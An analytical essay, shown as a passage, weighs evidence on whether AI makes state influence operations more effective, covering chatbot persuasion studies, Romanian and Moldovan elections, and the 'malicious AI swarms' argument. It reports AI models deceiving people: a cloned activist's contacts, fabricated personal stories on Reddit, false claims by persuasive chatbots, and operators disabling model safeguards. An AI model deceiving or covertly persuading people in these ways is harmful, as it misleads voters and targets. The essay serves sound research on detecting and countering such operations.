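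So the site published more without becoming less persuasive, but extra articles persuade more people only if they find more readers. It is also hard to attribute the whole increase to AI, because Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, less than three weeks after the change. A site about world politics would probably have published more, and on different subjects, even without AI. The comparison of persuasiveness is more reliable because it depends less on the amount of news.

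### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot, unlike an article, can respond to a person's objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversations persuade people more than written messages do. Almost 77,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments, which used 19 language models to try to persuade them on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, changed people's views 41 per cent more than a written message of about 200 words did, and one with GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, changed them 52 per cent more. When the researchers combined the most effective techniques, a conversation moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o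 remained.

The most persuasive models filled the conversation with factual claims, and they also tended to make more false claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual helped much less. This is a reason to doubt the value of the psychological profiles GoLaxy advertised, though its documents describe a system that would study people for much longer than a single chat.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' minds during election campaigns. About 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research found for campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters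 about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

A shift of 3.9 points is movement along a scale where 100 means full support for Harris, not the percentage of people who changed their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. The effect matters most for the smaller number of people near the middle.

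### Why a paid chat differs from a post in a feed

People in such experiments have agreed to take part and are paid to finish. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the average conversation lasted about nine minutes. A person on X may look at a post for two seconds and can leave if they dislike the message. The people hardest to persuade are also the most likely to scroll past, so an experiment that keeps them in the conversation can exaggerate the effect a post would have.

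Participants in an experiment also usually see only one side's case before giving their opinion, while voters in a real campaign hear from friends, journalists and opponents before election day. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) reviewed 49 field experiments on methods such as door-to-door canvassing and mail. Its best estimate of the average effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections was zero. Those campaigns openly said who they were and often sent real people to voters' homes, so a fake account with few followers would be unlikely to do better.

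Experiments could underestimate the effect of covert work because their participants knew they were talking to an AI, while the target of an infiltration thinks the other person is a friend or a colleague. The contacts of the cloned Iranian activist, for example, had long political conversations with somebody they trusted. Chatbot experiments are a better guide to that kind of operation than to mass posting, because participants and targets both take part in a conversation. But an operator can hold such conversations only with people who reply.

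### Studies of people in their own feeds

The best study of exposure to a state's fake accounts covers those run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, around the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combines survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with data on which posts each person could have seen. The same people answered in April and October 2016, so the researchers could look for changes of opinion.

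One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and the most exposed users were mainly strong Republicans. In the last month of the election campaign, an average user's feed contained about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from US politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

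This is good evidence against a large effect of those accounts, but it can't rule out a small one. About 78,000 votes in three states, roughly 0.06 per cent of all votes cast, decided the election. No survey of 1,500 people could detect a change of that size. The study also covers only Twitter and leaves out the emails that Russia stole and leaked, which newspapers and television reported on for weeks.

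Newer field studies suggest that what people see in their feeds can have some effect on their attitudes. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) studied 1,256 volunteers who installed a browser extension before the 2024 US election. For ten days, the extension moved posts up or down their X feeds if the posts expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy. Volunteers' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer of these posts, and cooled by about as much when they saw more.

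The volunteers were reading real posts in their own feeds, so the result is closer to ordinary life than one from a paid chat. But the extension moved a whole category of posts for everyone in a group, while a covert operation controls only its own posts, which may be four among hundreds. The study also measured feelings towards a party, which hostile posts may change more easily than a choice of candidate.

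Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran a more direct and much more controversial test, using AI to write comments for fake accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Some comments described invented personal experiences, including that of a rape survivor. According to a draft called *Can AI Change Your View?*, users credited the AI comments with changing their minds three to six times as often as they credited human ones. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish.

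The forum's users didn't know an AI had written the comments, so the experiment is closer to a covert operation than those with paid participants. But they had asked others to challenge their views, so they were unusually open to persuasion. Their public statements that a comment changed their mind are also a weak measure, because they may return to their old opinion a week later. The experiment doesn't show whether the same comments would work under ordinary political posts, and it is hard to see how anyone could test that ethically without telling people first.

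### An invented estimate

The calculation below uses invented percentages to show why a covert post with many views may change few minds. Suppose the post gets 30,000 genuine views, each from a different person.

| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the post | 30,000 genuine views | 30,000 |
| Don't already agree with it | 30 per cent | 9,000 |
| Change their minds | 5 per cent of those | 450 |
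| Still think so later | Half of those | 225 |

The post has a lasting effect on 225 people, or 0.75 per cent of those who saw it. Some of them won't vote, and others will vote the same way as before.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving each of the three shares would cut the number of people persuaded to about 28, and doubling each would raise it to 1,800. The 5 per cent is probably too high for a post that people see for a few seconds, but it could be too low for an invented scandal about a politician viewers know little about.

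Applying the 0.75 per cent to a campaign's total views would also be a mistake. For Shadow Play's 120 million views, it would give 900,000 persuaded people, more than the channels had subscribers. Many of those views presumably came from the same people, who can't change their minds afresh with each video. OpenAI counted some 255,000 views for 50 "Stop News" videos on YouTube, but found no sign that anyone had shared them further or cited them in the media. Nobody knows how many different people watched them, so even the first line of the table would be a guess.

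### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put far behind, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. On 4 December, Romania's president declassified intelligence documents about Georgescu's campaign on TikTok. They described about 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments of $381,000 from one supporter to people who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

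The documents are evidence of output and money. Videos about Georgescu got tens of millions of views, so there is also little doubt about reach. It is much less clear how many votes this changed, and the court didn't try to calculate the number. It ruled that voters had been misled and that candidates had not competed on equal terms. That can be a good legal reason to annul an election even if nobody knows who would have won a fair one.

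Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Marcel Ciolacu. To keep Georgescu out of the run-off, his opponents would have had to move about 175,000 of his voters to Ciolacu, or persuade about 350,000 of them to stay at home. With the invented figures above, gaining 350,000 votes would take about 1,560 posts with 30,000 genuine views each, with no person counted twice. That is a lot, but it isn't absurd given tens of millions of views. A smaller effect could have changed who came second, because Elena Lasconi beat Ciolacu by only 2,740 votes.

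Georgescu's success has other explanations. Many Romanians were angry about prices and distrusted the main parties. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then part of the government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said others had hijacked the campaign. If Snoop is right, some of the suspicious activity had a domestic sponsor, so not all of it should be attributed to Russia.

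The repeat election is some evidence that the demand for such a candidate was real. The authorities barred Georgescu from running, but another far-right candidate, George Simion, won 41 per cent in the first round in May 2025, compared with the roughly 37 per cent that he and Georgescu had won together the previous November. Simion then lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan. But the annulment angered many voters and may have increased Simion's support.

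The campaign may have changed very few votes, or enough to put Georgescu in the run-off. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone, and noted how hard it is to prove the effect of an online campaign. TikTok could help narrow the range of possible effects by using its records to identify users who were shown many Georgescu videos by its algorithm and similar users who were shown few. A survey could then compare how the two groups voted.

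The annulment was a political result, and a government response of this kind puts an operation in Category Six. But the annulment followed from the discovery of the campaign, so it would have happened whether or not the videos had persuaded anyone.

### Moldova's 2025 vote

In Moldova, by contrast, the side that Russia opposed won. In the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, President Maia Sandu's pro-European party, PAS, got just over 50 per cent of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. The main pro-Russian bloc got about 24 per cent of the vote.

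Several covert efforts had tried to prevent this. Anthropic later banned the former Sputnik Moldova editor who had spread false claims about Sandu before the vote. In August 2025 the main "Fish Food" user gave ChatGPT an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked it to write comments about the article. OpenAI found three of the comments on three Telegram channels, each with a link to the article, which had appeared on REST Media, an outlet that researchers have tied to Rybar.

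The BBC found a larger network by sending a reporter undercover. Organisers offered to pay people in Moldova to post pro-Russian material and told them to write it with ChatGPT. The BBC connected the network to at least 90 TikTok accounts, whose videos had received more than 23 million views since January, almost ten for each of Moldova's roughly 2.4 million people. Some of the viewers may have been abroad or fake, but the campaign almost certainly reached many real voters.

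The campaign failed politically, since PAS kept its majority, but it may still have persuaded some voters. The party's support had fallen since 2021, when it won 63 seats and almost 53 per cent of the vote. Russian propaganda might have caused part of the loss, but so might high energy prices or the ordinary disappointment that governing parties face after four years in power.

The authorities' efforts to resist the interference make the result even harder to interpret. Police arrested dozens of people before the vote, and election officials excluded two pro-Russian parties in the final days. Supporters of these measures can argue that the campaign would have worked without them, while critics can argue that the exclusions themselves helped PAS. The result fits both arguments, because we can't tell from it how the vote would have gone without the propaganda or the countermeasures.

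The margin does put a rough limit on the effect. The campaign did not take away PAS's majority, which would have required moving five more seats, or very roughly 70,000 votes, from PAS to other parties in parliament. A much smaller effect would have been enough to change the result a year earlier, when Moldovans voted in a referendum on writing the goal of joining the European Union into the constitution. The "yes" side won by fewer than 11,000 votes out of about 1.5 million. A campaign that moved 0.4 per cent of voters from "yes" to "no" would have reversed the result, and an ordinary opinion poll would not have detected a shift that small.

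## The argument that AI makes states more powerful in this field

The elections in Romania and Moldova can't show how much influence AI gives a state. Some researchers still expect the gain to be large. The argument for this has four premises:

1. AI cuts the cost of false identities and tailored messages.
2. Cost and a shortage of skilled people were what held states back.
3. AI can now keep up convincing contact with many chosen targets at once.
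4. Defences will not improve as fast.

The conclusion is that states will gain influence they could not have had before.

Much of the support comes from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 22 researchers that *Science* published in 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Schroeder and colleagues present most of the harms as possibilities. They are concerned with domestic politicians as well as foreign states, so they support the argument's premises but do not make exactly this argument.

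### Cheaper messages and identities

The idea that AI would make influence operations cheaper dates back to at least 2023, when *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, by researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, predicted more operators, larger campaigns, and messages that would be more persuasive and harder to trace. Axios reported that in August 2025 Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters that operators were working with unprecedented speed and efficiency.

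Sadek and Fulde-Hardy compared the 2023 forecast with campaigns that Graphika and others had documented. They agreed that operators were producing more material faster, but found its quality still low. Presenters moved stiffly, images contained broken text, and some profile pictures still had an AI tool's watermark. One network, very likely based in China, used AI to summarise and translate articles from the state broadcaster CGTN. Some of its preview images still showed CGTN's logo, which revealed the source.

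Supporters of the argument can reply that these mistakes come from careless operators, since anyone can crop out a logo. Careless campaigns are easier to catch, so the published cases may be sloppier than the rest. Newer data from Two Six Technologies suggest quality is improving. Pro-Russian fake accounts on X used a median of two languages in 2024 and six in 2026, and the share of their original posts with images more than quadrupled.

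But the same data show no major increase in active fake accounts. Each year the firm found between 5,000 and 11,000 for Russia and as many for China. AI has clearly made it cheaper to write, translate and illustrate messages. It has saved less on identities, because operators still need accounts that platforms will accept and that other people have a reason to follow.

### What held states back

Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, to illustrate the limits of human labour. Staff cost money, can only work so fast and are slow to find out which messages are effective.

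In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the main limits are attention and trust. People have only so much time, and most get their news from a few sources they already know. Those who want false stories can easily find them, so producing more of them doesn't create more readers. Better quality may not help much either. Simon and Altay expect a poor phone video shared by the BBC to have far more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

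The 2016 campaign fits their view at least as well as it fits the labour explanation. Strong Republicans saw most of the Russian posts, and cheaper posts would mostly have given them more of what they already agreed with. Simon and Altay also cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million American voters were each shown an average of 754 political adverts over eight months. The adverts had minimal effects, even though the advertising campaign had paid for the voters' attention.

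The US military can afford plenty of writers, but it also pays to get its messages seen. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's influence campaigns since 2022 have bought adverts to reach millions of people. Some of those people asked Grok, X's chatbot, about the adverts or attached corrections to them.

One reply to the scarcity argument is that operators can exploit people's trust in chatbots. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Brandt describes a Russia-linked fake video that accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. Voters who would have ignored the video might have believed a chatbot, but only if they asked it about the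 subject.

Another reply is that a campaign can matter without changing anyone's beliefs. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about their study of Storm-1516, the Russian operation that invents witnesses. The study followed 11 false stories about things that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had supposedly bought, including a yacht, a villa in Egypt and Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and a yacht in the same post before the yacht story appeared, so Warren and Linvill could attribute later posts that mentioned both to the story. On average, posts about each story made up about 8 per cent of all posts about Zelenskyy on X in the following week. Linvill argues that this can influence policymakers, who may mistake what people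 discuss for what they believe.

This is good evidence that a covert campaign can get attention, although a simple word count would include posts that mocked or debunked a story. The 11 stories were also well documented, so the average may leave out stories that nobody noticed. But Storm-1516 got this attention through influencers who already had followers, so its success supports Simon and Altay's view of what is scarce, while showing that a state can buy some of it.

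Labour was a more important limit on work that needs a skilled person for each target. The China-based user who sought informants in Syria could not have written to them in Arabic without Claude or a translator. Simon and Altay's argument is about voters in democracies and has little bearing on this kind of work.

### Keeping up many conversations

An AI that befriends people in order to mislead them is no longer hypothetical. In the case of the cloned Iranian activist, a model held political conversations with the activist's contacts, and apparently none of them noticed. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) had mentioned the possibility in a footnote and set it aside as "entirely speculative".

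Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to go much further, with thousands of personas that find receptive communities, test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses experiments that have shown chatbots can shift voters' preferences.

The evidence for such a system in real use is much thinner. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026), by the lead author of the swarms paper, describes software that simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. The simulated population's beliefs shifted, but the researcher had configured how they could change. The result shows that the software can run and record a simulated campaign of that size, but not how real people would respond.

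Real campaigns run by AI agents have been less impressive. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, calls the agents' fake accounts "crude". As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one GoLaxy's documents describe.

First attempts are often crude, and AI agents are improving quickly, so the lack of a good example so far is a poor guide to the next few years. But this reply turns the premise into a forecast, when it was a claim about what AI can do now. The public evidence so far shows one case of convincing contact with dozens of people, and others where the contact reached many more people but was unconvincing.

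### Whether defences will fall behind

Schroeder and colleagues describe defence as an arms race. Many detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike, so agents that each write and post differently should be harder to find. Frenkel and colleagues describe campaigns that used open-weight models, and in most of them the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts.

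Enforcement can be slow too. *The Soviet Union spent billions infiltrating the West*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, notes that Doppelgänger had replacement web domains running within 24 hours after the US seized its earlier ones in September 2024. The US government may also have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations, as Jackson says in the interview with Warren and Linvill.

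However, defenders can also use AI, and AI agents leave many of the same traces as people. OpenAI reports that operators typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, which investigators already know how to trace. In NATO StratCom's experiment with cheap bots, platforms removed a much larger share of the fake accounts in 2025 than a year earlier, even though AI models had improved.

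Schroeder and colleagues think defence is possible. They want platforms to monitor coordination constantly, with public audits, and to offer users "AI shields" that label or hide suspicious posts. These measures would be meant to make attacks more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because some fake activity raises the engagement figures that bring in revenue, even though too many bots would drive users away.

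So far, nobody has shown that defences are falling behind in general. Whether they do will depend partly on budgets and laws. The US cutbacks were a political choice that AI did not make necessary.

### When one target is enough

Getting attention is less of an obstacle when an operator is targeting one particular person. An official may well answer a polite email from a consultancy, and a dissident will probably read the abuse under their posts.

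Scale could matter more for infiltration than for persuasion. As an invented example, suppose each person a recruiter approaches has a 0.5 per cent chance of handing over something useful and a 1 per cent chance of reporting the approach.

| People approached | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

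If about one in 200 conversations with potential informants succeeds, a recruiter working alone, who might manage 20, would probably fail. With an AI that could hold 1,000 equally well, the recruiter could expect about five successes. Five informants could be very valuable, even though changing five voters' minds would hardly ever affect an election.

Someone would also almost certainly report the recruiter. If all the messages came from the same front company, one report could expose the whole operation. Separate fronts would limit the damage, but each needs its own website, accounts and payment route, and AI doesn't make all of these easy to set up. A person must still judge whether an informant is telling the truth.

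The premises therefore fit infiltration better than mass persuasion, but there is little proof that AI has made infiltration more successful. No AI-assisted recruiter is publicly known to have obtained secrets, and North Korean workers were getting jobs under false identities before ChatGPT existed.

Coercion doesn't even require the target's trust. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to direct tailored abuse at dissidents, journalists and others, with personas that adapt to each reply. The target may withdraw from public life before anyone can show that the abuse is coordinated. Their prediction is plausible because harassment takes a lot of labour. The user with ties to Chinese law enforcement claimed that 300 people did such work in one province, and agents could probably replace many of them.

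AI adds less to threats against a critic's family, because a government gains little from knowing where the relatives live unless its police can reach them.

### Who gains from lower costs

Even if all four premises are true, a state won't necessarily become more powerful, because its rivals can use the same tools. If cost was the main barrier, removing it should most help those with the least money. The Mojahedin, a political operator in Kenya and a French advertising agency can now do work that once needed a much larger staff. A rich state may lose part of its advantage, and all of these operators compete for the same readers.

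Analysts who accept that AI improves operations are often cautious about concluding that it makes states more powerful. DiResta writes that it remains uncertain whether foreign campaigns influence public opinion, even if AI improves them. Brandt describes AI as "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such operations. Recorded Future (2026) judged that AI had almost certainly improved Iran's tactics in its conflict with the United States and Israel but had not fundamentally changed its strategy. However, internet blackouts in Iran limited what the company's analysts could see.

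Even if these views are correct, some states could still gain power, for example if faster research lets a security service watch more of its critics.

### What operators tell their sponsors

Some of the evidence that states are gaining power comes from people they pay to run influence campaigns. According to files leaked from the Social Design Agency in 2024 and reported on by VSquare and other outlets, the agency's bots wrote 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year, or about 280,000 a day. Even if that number is accurate, it doesn't show that anyone read the comments. Thomas Rid, a scholar of disinformation, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the agency's staff had misled their sponsors about its impact.

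A sponsor in Moscow can't easily check what voters in Germany think, so a contractor has good reason to report whatever number looks best. AI could make this problem worse, because it lets a contractor produce many more comments for the same money, and several operators have already used ChatGPT to polish their reports. A government could spend more on influence and know less about what it gets for the money.

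Investigators who read these reports may also be misled, because the status reports, sales brochures and dashboards that AI companies find were all made to impress someone. Some of the claims in them can be corroborated. For example, the Russian operators who exaggerated other successes also reported a school event in Peru that local media covered. But a claim of success is evidence that AI has made a state more powerful only if sources outside the operation support it.

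### When exposure helps the operator

Exposing a failed campaign can also give it an audience it didn't reach by itself. OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the Chinese campaign against American data centres, but its report led to news coverage. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reported that the campaign had achieved basically nothing, and many of its readers had probably never seen the original posts. OpenAI argues that the campaign mattered because it showed Chinese operators testing messages against AI infrastructure. That is a fair reason to warn other companies, but a weaker reason to seek wide publicity.

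Rid thought anxious Western coverage had given Doppelgänger its biggest boost. A contractor can show such coverage to its sponsor. Corrections usually have to repeat a false claim, which can make it more familiar.

Repeated warnings may also make people distrust accurate information. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which people who had watched a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that the video was fake. The participants saw only one short clip and the researchers did not test them again later, so the effect may have been brief. Politicians can exploit this distrust by dismissing real recordings as AI-made, a tactic known as the "liar's dividend". Simon and Altay think its success depends more on whether supporters want to believe the denial than on the technology. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure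 because it spreads confusion. They also suggest that people may falsely accuse real users of being bots.

Secrecy also does harm, because editors can't remove articles by invented journalists if nobody tells them, and other companies can't search for accounts they have never heard of. Brandt wants AI companies to publish threat reports regularly for these reasons. Companies could reduce the harm from publicity by sharing technical details directly with those who can act on them, and by stating at the top of any public report how few people a campaign reached.

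Researchers could use the method that Warren and Linvill applied to the Zelenskyy stories to measure whether exposing a campaign spreads its false claims further. They would need a false claim with a distinctive word, and would count how often people used that word before and after an investigator exposed the campaign.
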